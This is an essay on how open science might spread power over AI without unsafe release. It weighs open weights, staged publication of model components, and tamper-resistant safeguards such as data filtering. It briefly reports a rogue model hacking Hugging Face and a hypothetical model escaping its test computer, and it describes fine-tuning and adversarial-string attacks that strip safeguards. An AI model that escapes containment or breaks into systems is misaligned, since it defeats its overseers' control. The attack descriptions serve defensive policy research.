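# How open science could spread power over AI without unsafe release

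## The dispute over openness and concentrated control

Open science means sharing methods, data, results and tools so that outsiders can check the work and build on it. The practice has become contentious in AI, where a few companies hold most of the knowledge, computing power and models at the leading edge. Publishing everything would weaken their control, but it would also give people who want to do harm access to the most capable systems. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), the academic researchers Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez asked what mechanisms could decentralise power through open science without compromising safety. They saw their field dividing between people prepared to leave AI to a handful of laboratories and people prepared to let powerful models spread without adequate oversight, and they thought both camps' fears were justified.

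Asawa and Gonzalez argue that open science need not include publishing models. They cite the patent system, which gave inventors temporary protection in return for disclosing how their inventions worked, as evidence that a society can build arrangements between total secrecy and total disclosure. They would like new public-interest research institutions to operate between those extremes.

### What publishing a model involves

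A language model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through it, measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce them. Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips. The trained model is stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run or alter it without asking the developer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

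Most people who use frontier models never have a copy of the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the company's computers return answers. The company can log what people ask, refuse some requests, change a filter overnight or close an account.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. This is less open than "open source" suggests because, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes, the developer need not provide the full training code or the data, so outsiders can run and change the model but may be unable to rebuild it. They change it mainly by fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to Portuguese tax law, but it can also undo the developer's precautions. *Open Questions On Open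 Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that if a developer has trained a model not to help with hacking, anybody in the world can download it and train it to hack.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. The Next Web observed in its report on the dispute that a company can pull a product from sale but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A developer that keeps its weights private can still decide to release them later.

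Withholding a model or its code does not reliably prevent others from obtaining or reproducing it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and a week later someone leaked them to the public. Google researchers developed a technique for cloning styles in AI-generated images and withheld their code for fear of misuse, but one outsider reproduced the technique in eleven days. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) cite both cases to warn against judging a release policy by its stated intent. Delaying release may also have effects that are hard to reverse, if customers, laws and research careers adapt to a few suppliers in the meantime.

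### Restricting access because of misuse

People who would restrict access to AI models argue from what the models can do. Asawa and Gonzalez do not side with them, but they concede that recent models have made it easier to find exploitable flaws in software, and that each generation appears to offer more potential help to someone developing a biological weapon. For some tools, the risks of open access are large relative to the benefits. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery, which directly benefits a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but which a malicious user could easily use to search for new toxins.

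In a post of 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that open release would let protection keep up with attack in biology. Defenders of openness usually argue that it would, because everyone gets the same model. Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even if all went well. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that discovers its mistake after release has no remedy. Together, these points mean that the case for restriction needs only a small chance of something very bad, even if misuse is rare.

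The best reply in the recent literature accepts most of those premises. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, expects that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that the first small AI-assisted attack will panic governments into banning whatever needs banning. He adds that the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorist incidents is zero. He acknowledges one weakness in his argument, that such attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. I think irreversibility creates another.

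A ban after a first, small attack would stop later releases but leave every earlier download in place. It would therefore prevent a larger disaster only if the model used in the first attack were incapable of causing one.

### Opening models because concentrated control is a danger

On the other side of the dispute, Asawa and Gonzalez write that if the law confined frontier models to a few laboratories, a few unelected people would decide how society deploys the technology, who may use it and on what terms, and many businesses would depend on the same few suppliers. On this view, such a concentration of power is itself the greatest existential risk, and open weights counter it by creating competition. Astral Codex Ten argues that users can own an AI only if its weights are open, because otherwise a company lends it to them under rules that the company can change.

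Control over knowledge matters as much as control over products. Officials who want to regulate frontier AI must learn about it largely from the companies they would regulate. Asawa and Gonzalez cautiously compare this with nuclear weapons. Nobody would have gained from publishing every detail of a bomb, but independent scientists and public bodies understood the underlying physics well enough to warn of the consequences and challenge government policy. By contrast, fewer and fewer people outside private laboratories know how the most capable AI systems are made or what they can do.

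This camp also gained a practical argument in July 2026, when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The case is good evidence that a supplier's blanket restrictions can leave a legitimate defender without the models it needs. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, since a supplier could instead make exceptions for defenders it has vetted. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, keeping the weights while giving chosen organisations early access to its cyber models to find and fix flaws.

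Asawa and Gonzalez share the concern about concentrated control of AI but doubt that open weights alone would solve it. Few organizations can afford the data, staff and computing power needed to train a frontier model, and the return on giving the model away is uncertain, so private markets will fund too few attempts. Even if an attempt succeeded, nobody yet knows how to enforce safeguards on weights once they are public, and a government that already restricts some closed models would be very unlikely to allow the release of an open equivalent. Weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave control of the strongest systems as concentrated as before.

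Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July, has since complicated the point about markets. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland of Bloomberg, says it "rivals offerings from Anthropic and OpenAI". Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by about six months. If that is right, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one about six months later.

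Both camps have money at stake. The frontier laboratories know the most about the risks, but the rules they ask for could also keep out competitors, which is why Asawa and Gonzalez call it naive to take their recommendations at face value. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and the heads of Microsoft and Palantir have promoted such models to customers as a way to control costs. These interests are a reason to check the arguments closely, but they do not show which argument is wrong.

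### Four kinds of power

"Spreading power" can mean several things, and people who speak of "democratising AI" rarely specify which. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the language processing and machine learning papers that invoke democratisation state no goal for it. The goals stated in the rest are mostly easier access and use. Seger and colleagues distinguish between using AI, building it, profiting from it and having a say over it. A mechanism can spread any one of these without spreading the others.

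ChatGPT lets many people use AI. Someone with little schooling can draft a formal complaint with it, and a programmer can write code. But OpenAI keeps the weights and the revenue, and it decides what the model will refuse.

Grants of computing time let more people build AI models they could not otherwise afford to build. Seger and colleagues describe BigScience, a project with French government funding in which more than a thousand volunteers spent a year developing BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Such support does not by itself give the public a model to use, since publishing the model is a separate decision. It also does not give the builders a share of the large companies' profits or a vote on what those companies release.

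The Windfall Clause is the clearest example of a proposal to share profit. A company that adopted it would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. A distributor would then pass the money to welfare projects. The company would keep the technology and make every decision about it.

Companies can give the public a say over AI without sharing model weights, computing power or dividends. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, cite Meta's Community Forums, in which members of the public deliberate on questions the company faces, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input for the principles behind a model. Participants' say is still limited unless the company commits to act on the result.

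Given this distinction, one common defence of open release is incomplete. As head of Stability AI, Emad Mostaque justified publishing the image generator Stable Diffusion by arguing that "a centralised, unelected entity" should not control the world's most powerful technology. Seger and colleagues observe that he did not address who should make such a high-stakes decision about release, or how. Publication let many people use and build on the model, but Stability AI itself decided to release it.

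Seger and colleagues therefore rank having a say above the other three. A public that could choose might restrict access to some models, as it does with certain medicines, and they would consider that restriction the democratic outcome. Their argument is persuasive within one country but harder to apply across borders, because existing democratic institutions only have authority in their own jurisdictions, while a model can be downloaded anywhere.

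### The two letters of July 2026

The dispute escalated in Washington within a week. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two leading American laboratories as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just appeared, and a White House official had accused the company of building it by improper distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions, and many in the industry feared a ban on open models.

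On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number of companies at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft, which hosts a copy of the letter, reported more than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August. The longer list includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. It also includes OpenAI, which had been warning about open models days earlier.

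The signatories ask policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying and no sweeping limits on distillation. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a broad community can find and repair flaws in a model it can examine. In the terms of Seger and colleagues, the letter is about use, building and profit. The signatories say little about who should decide whether to release a particular model, and the letter does not commit any of them to publishing anything.

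Amodei replied for Anthropic in a post on 27 July, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and he wanted testing before release to settle both questions.

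Astral Codex Ten called this ambiguous, saying that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and that Amodei did not specify what should happen then. The concern is reasonable, because if developers cannot prevent safeguards from being removed from published weights, a mandatory test with a single pass mark could block the strongest open models even without an explicit ban.

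On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces its full text. The employees warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

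The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By the next day the total had reached 1,224. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

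The employees' letter is about having a say in how fast AI is developed, and it does not mention open weights. The two letters do not contradict each other, and OpenAI backed both. They could still conflict in practice, because an agreement to slow down would bind only the developers that joined it, while everyone else could build on published weights. Someone might reasonably want weaker models to be widely available and development of the strongest to slow down. Amodei's position is close to this, and it depends on a test that can distinguish the two kinds of model before their weights are released.

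## Deciding which parts of frontier knowledge to publish

The test that Amodei wants would determine whether a developer may publish a model's weights. Developers could also publish a great deal without the weights, such as which data they used, how they ran the training and what went wrong afterwards. These give outsiders different kinds of power and carry different risks, so a developer or a government can decide about each one separately.

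*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups: the model itself, materials that help outsiders judge its risks, and materials that help them build a copy. Training data helps with both judging and copying, because auditors can search it for bias and nobody can rebuild the same model without it.

### What each part gives away

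Weights are usable only with the architecture, the code that sets out a model's structure. Anyone who has both can run or fine-tune the model very cheaply, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. *Democratising AI*, which Elizabeth Seger also led, distinguishes four kinds of power. Publishing weights spreads the power to use and build AI. It also spreads some of the profit, because users no longer pay the developer.

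Publishing a model's weights gives the most direct help to people who want to do harm. Anyone could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Researchers also used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with harmful requests. A developer can delay publication or share the weights only with approved people, but those people can pass them on, as happened with LLaMA.

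Training data can help explain a model's outputs, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Publishing it would give more influence to regulators and to people whose work or private details it contains, and would help other developers build models. Some of the data is dangerous or private, but much of the difficulty in publishing it is legal. All Things Open notes that the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. A developer can instead publish a description of its data and let auditors search the data on machines the developer controls.

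With the training code, an organisation that has the data and computing power can train the model from scratch. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could do this for a frontier model, so publishing code spreads the power to build much less widely than publishing weights does. The settings used with the code are also valuable, because finding good ones takes many expensive trial runs. A developer can share code and settings with selected partners first and publish them later.

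Architecture and training methods are ideas, so they can spread through papers or through engineers who change employers. Engineers never write some of them down. Seger and colleagues list this tacit knowledge as a separate component, often helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. Publishing methods helps other developers build models, but it also does harm indirectly, because a method that makes training cheaper is available to careless or hostile developers too. Delaying publication suits methods better than permanent secrecy, since hundreds of employees may know them and their commercial value falls as competitors find their own solutions.

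Evaluation results mainly help people have a say in decisions about AI. A legislator who knows that a model failed a safety test can act on it without being able to run the model. Scores alone give an attacker little help, but a record of successful hacking attempts shows how to repeat them, and a test loses its value once developers have trained on its questions. Developers can publish the scores and methods, and share the attack records and test questions only with vetted evaluators. Delaying the scores would defeat their purpose, because people need them while they can still influence the model's release.

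Publishing safety methods helps other developers build models that are harder to misuse and helps outsiders judge a company's precautions. But a filter's code shows an attacker what the developer tried to block. Some safety methods also improve the product. For example, training on human ratings makes a model's answers less toxic and more helpful. A developer can publish the general method immediately and show the exact filter rules only to vetted testers.

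Incident reports describe failures, such as a model breaking into a system without permission, so that regulators and other developers can try to prevent similar ones. Full technical detail could help someone repeat the attack, so a developer can reasonably withhold it until the people affected have fixed the flaw. A longer delay would mostly protect the developer from embarrassment.

### Scales of openness

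Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, based her six-level scale of access on systems released between 2018 and 2022. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. Hosted access lets people use a system through a website or app, such as ChatGPT. API access lets researchers do more, sometimes including fine-tuning, while the developer tracks what they do. A downloadable system lacks some parts, often the training data, while a fully open system includes all of them.

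Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, and that the most powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Her scale gives each system a single position, which makes it easy to use but hides differences in how open the system's parts are. For example, a company that offers only API access might publish a full account of its data and incidents, or nothing.

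Publishing a part does not ensure that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, therefore look at who can afford the hardware, who has suitable software and skills, and whether a part meets a user's needs, for example by working in their language. They calculated that running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Running it uncompressed with the longest inputs took twelve, or about $300,000. DeepSeek charged $1.10 through its API for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its own large open-weight model. Such releases therefore gave most people a cheap supplier, but only those who could pay for the hardware could run the models themselves. Smaller models narrow this gap, since some distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model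 run on a personal computer.

Two other scales set conditions for calling a model open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says that an open-source AI system must leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", but need not provide the data itself. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the organisation's own forum, attacks this exemption as a retreat from what the software definition has required for decades. Requiring developers to release the data would exclude any model trained on medical records or other data that its developer cannot legally share.

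*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) distinguishes how much a developer releases from how freely others may use it. It lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires developers to release the architecture, final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training and testing, and Open Science adds the datasets, a detailed research paper and weights saved during training. Every required component except raw datasets must carry an appropriate open licence. Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open, but it does not qualify for any of the three classes because its licence restricts some uses.

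Both the Open Source Initiative's definition and the framework require published weights as a minimum. A laboratory that published its data, code, papers and test results but withheld the weights would not qualify under either, even though it had shared most of what a researcher needs to understand the model. Because neither standard measures danger, a government could use them to check whether a company's claim to openness is honest, but not to decide what the company should publish.

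Seger and colleagues recommend standards based on what people can do with each combination of components. For instance, architecture and weights are enough to run a model, but rebuilding it from the architecture and training code also requires data and a large budget.

### Pursuing the aims of open-sourcing by other means

Seger and colleagues argue that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. They expect open release of such models to help attackers more than defenders, because attackers can remove safeguards, safety flaws are hard to fix, and many users will not install the fixes. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not yet reached the most extreme level of risk. Their case also depends on showing that people can get many of the benefits of open-sourcing in other ways.

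| Aim | Less risky means | What a freely downloadable model would still add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Access for independent auditors; teams that attack the model to find faults; staged release; rewards for members of the public who report faults | Tests that the developer cannot restrict |
| Progress in applications and safety | Reviewed plug-ins; downloads for vetted recipients; research APIs; large prizes; a share of company profits for safety research | Work by people whom nobody thought to approve |
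| Wider control | Citizens' assemblies; boards that the public helps choose; a controlling share held by a public trust; regulation | A copy that the developer cannot withdraw |

The argument is fairly strong for evaluation, because many tests only require asking a model questions and reading its answers, which an API allows. There is less evidence for offering rewards to the public. An early OpenAI trial for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but OpenAI said they revealed little that its own testers had missed. Research on a model's internal workings needs nearly full access, which a company could give to selected researchers without publishing the weights.

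Governments could also require large laboratories to release scaled-down models distilled from their largest ones, as Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position*. They say that safety methods developed on small models carry over to bigger ones. Researchers would then have models that no company could take back. They could not use them to study everything, because small models do not reliably show abilities that emerge only in large ones, even after training on the large models' outputs, as Seger and colleagues point out.

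The argument is weakest on control. Asawa and Gonzalez object that in current outside evaluations the laboratories still decide who gets access, when, and how much of the result becomes public. Seger and colleagues acknowledge this danger of "independence by permissions", in which researchers may do honest work but the developer chooses which questions they can study. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further, warning that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism".

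Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests, rather than the developer, should decide which researchers get access. That would answer much of the objection if the body could overrule the company. They also observe that open release shifts less control than it appears to, because the original developer can absorb outside improvements into its own products and hire the people who made them. Even so, open release has an advantage over access by permission, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer changes its mind.

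### Publishing methods after a delay

A method that a company has good reason to keep secret today can still be published later. Asawa and Gonzalez cite patents as a precedent. A patent normally protects an invention for up to 20 years, and the inventor must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to follow. They do not suggest patenting models, and patents would suit training methods badly, because a patent holder has to notice that a competitor is using the invention and many training methods leave little trace in the finished model. A fixed period of secrecy would protect a company better and guarantee the public that the secrecy will end.

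Google DeepMind already delays some of its research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, that the company had made publication harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the company holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

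DeepMind decides which of its research to delay, so it can withhold findings to serve its own interests. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These are second-hand accounts of what employees told a newspaper, so they do not establish how often this happens, but any company would be tempted to do the same.

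A public scheme could require a company to deposit an account of a model's architecture, training methods, code and settings within a month of first selling access to it. The holder of the deposit would publish it twelve months after that first sale unless an independent reviewer found a specific danger, and the company would have to justify any extension again each year. The whole deposit could be held to the Open Source Initiative's test for data information, which requires enough detail for a skilled team to build a substantially equivalent system.

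The twelve-month delay before publication is a guess. If the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, competitors will usually have matched a model before its methods are published. The company would then lose little by publishing. Regulators and academics would still learn from the methods, because competitors that catch up don't have to explain how they did it.

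Deciding who should hold the file is harder. A company could keep the file itself, which would limit the risk of theft but leave it free to miss the deadline. A government agency could enforce the deadline, but holding every leading laboratory's secrets in one place would attract spies and give the government considerable power over the industry. The public-interest institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez want could hold the files if they could match the laboratories' security. Or the company could keep the file and give the institution only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would expose later rewriting, but it would not show that the account was complete.

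Companies could evade the scheme by writing vague descriptions, leaving crucial knowledge unwritten, claiming that a commercial secret was a safety risk, or training their models in a country that had not joined. The institution could detect some vague descriptions by paying an independent team to train a small model from them. But some methods only matter at full scale, and testing those would cost nearly as much as the original training run.

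### The case against publishing methods

Published methods help developers who are behind, including those who take fewer precautions. Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from *Public Intelligence*, a July 2026 blog post by an advocate of openness. It says that good image-recognition models went from something only Google could train to something a person could build on a desktop computer in less than a year. It predicts similar savings for language models if developers publish everything. Those savings would let more people build AI, but they would also make it harder to rely on training costs to keep a dangerous ability scarce.

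Seger and colleagues cite estimates that matching GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 by September 2022. Better chips account for part of that drop, and some of the better algorithms were unpublished, so the figures overstate how much published methods lowered the cost. Withholding methods also delays others for only a limited time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI announced a closed model and DeepSeek announced a comparable open-weight one.

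A lone attacker can download published weights and use them the same day, but a published method is useful only to someone who can pay for a training run, a group that may be growing. *Public Intelligence* puts the cost of training the DeepSeek and Moonshot models at "arguably" under ten million dollars, though it notes that nobody has precise estimates. If that is roughly right, many companies and every government could afford to use what a frontier laboratory publishes.

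This is a good reason to delay publishing methods that sharply reduce the cost of training, and to have them reviewed first. Test scores, incident reports and most safety methods do much less to strengthen a competitor's model, so it is a poor reason to withhold them. Publishing safety methods can also help careless developers, who most need to improve theirs.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron, which is more capable than every open-weight model. Tests show that it gives substantial help to hackers but little help to anyone developing a biological weapon. During one test, it escaped from the isolated computer the company was running it on.

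| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Withhold | Users could remove the safeguards against hacking, and the company could not recall the files. |
| Small model distilled from Heron | Publish later | The company must first check whether it has inherited the hacking ability. |
| Description of the training data | Publish now | Outsiders can look for bias and misuse of copyrighted work without receiving the works themselves. |
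| Licensed news archive | Withhold | The licence forbids redistribution; the data description can say where to buy the archive. |
| Architecture, training code and settings | Publish later | Twelve months protects the investment, and a deposit made now prevents later rewriting. |
| Method that halved the cost of training | Publish later | It would bring Heron's abilities within reach of more developers, so a reviewer checks it before the twelve months end. |
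| Test scores, including failures | Publish now | Regulators and customers need them before they decide how to treat Heron. |
| Records of successful hacking tests | Share with vetted groups | Evaluators need to check the results, but the records contain working attacks. |
| Safety training method | Publish now | Competitors can adopt it, and critics can look for weaknesses. |
| Exact filter rules | Share with vetted groups | Attackers would write requests to avoid them. |
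| Summary of the escape | Publish now | Other laboratories may be running tests on similar computers. |
| Technical steps of the escape | Publish later | The software's maintainers need time to repair the flaw. |

The company also has to consider these decisions together, even if each looks sensible alone. After twelve months, a wealthy developer could combine the architecture, code, settings and data description with the cheaper training method and build something close to Heron. Publishing the methods would then help that developer almost as much as publishing the weights. The reviewer should therefore ask what someone could build from the next item and everything already public, and extend the delay if they could build a model whose weights the company would still withhold.

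## Building safeguards that survive in published weights

If the company in the last example had published Heron's weights, it would have lost every precaution that depends on running the model on its own computers. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers also can no longer see what people do with a model once it is published. Any safeguard meant to work after publication therefore has to be in the weights.

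Most developers build one safeguard into the weights through refusal training. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust the weights until it declines such requests. The model learns to withhold what it knows, but the knowledge remains, so a little further training can bring the answers back. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), a few harmful examples can be enough. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of model variants whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing.

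Developers have also tried to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant versions withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Much recent research therefore aims to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

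### Filtering the training data

An attacker cannot revive knowledge that a model never had, and must teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to keep out knowledge that served as a fairly harmless stand-in for expertise in biological weapons, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, an existing multiple-choice test.

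The researchers' filter worked in two stages. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program approved every training document that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the collection with little computation. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, then read the rest and separated hazardous material from ordinary biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged.

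When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

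Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. This scarcity would protect the public only until one capable group succeeded, because that group could then share its altered copy of the model with everyone.

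A larger gap in filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions about biological threats, and the models used them well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They note that someone who can find the passages could read them without a model. That is reassuring for a weak model, but a strong one could explain and connect documents that a novice would not understand.

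Filtering also works less well on behaviour than on facts. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues trained small models on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report that some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data, and that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better. They suspect that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, without precise knowledge, and that it may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. The details of a virus, by contrast, come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

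### Stronger filters and their costs

Later experiments made filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered one with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. To match a model trained with whole-document filtering, it needed about one thirtieth. The model filtered by words and phrases scored near chance on two medical exams, though it also lost a little knowledge of biology.

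The method depends on accurate labels. Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but this somewhat reduces the model's other abilities.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained models against the material they had filtered out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Undoing this took an attacker about three times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone in their smallest model, and 20 times as much in their largest, which had about a billion weights. The model's error on biology questions also rose, but only about a seventh as much as its error on medical ones.

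Even after a twentyfold increase, the attack requires little data. On the largest model, it took 2.09 million tokens, roughly the text of twenty novels, or 0.01% of the model's training data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this, and that every defence they tested eventually failed.

The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied are a harder case for filtering, because the missing data is easy to get. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict things like the effect of a mutation. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights and left out the proteins of viruses. This made the largest models markedly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while they stayed about as good with other proteins. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model cost between $47 and $79 in computing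 time. The viral sequences came from a public database, so these models would lack the protection that scarce data might give a language model. The developers of two well-known open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also left out viral data as a safeguard.

Filtering also carries a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events or unwelcome opinions, and that someone who filters a public dataset influences every later model trained on it. A developer that wants to spread power should therefore publish its criteria for removal, even if it keeps the removed documents private, so that the public can tell which subjects were deliberately left out of the model.

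### Training against simulated attacks

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a different method, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer simulates several steps of a fine-tuning attack on the model and measures how harmful the result is. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, while also training on ordinary examples to preserve the model's useful abilities. After many rounds, the model should be difficult to make harmful through fine-tuning.

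Refusals that survive in published weights would address part of what filtering misses, because the model could decline to work with a dangerous document that a user supplies. But if someone removes the refusals, the knowledge is still there.

Developers can train safeguards only against attacks they think of. Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues found that evaluations had overstated how durable such safeguards were. O'Brien and colleagues cite that work as evidence that TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run.

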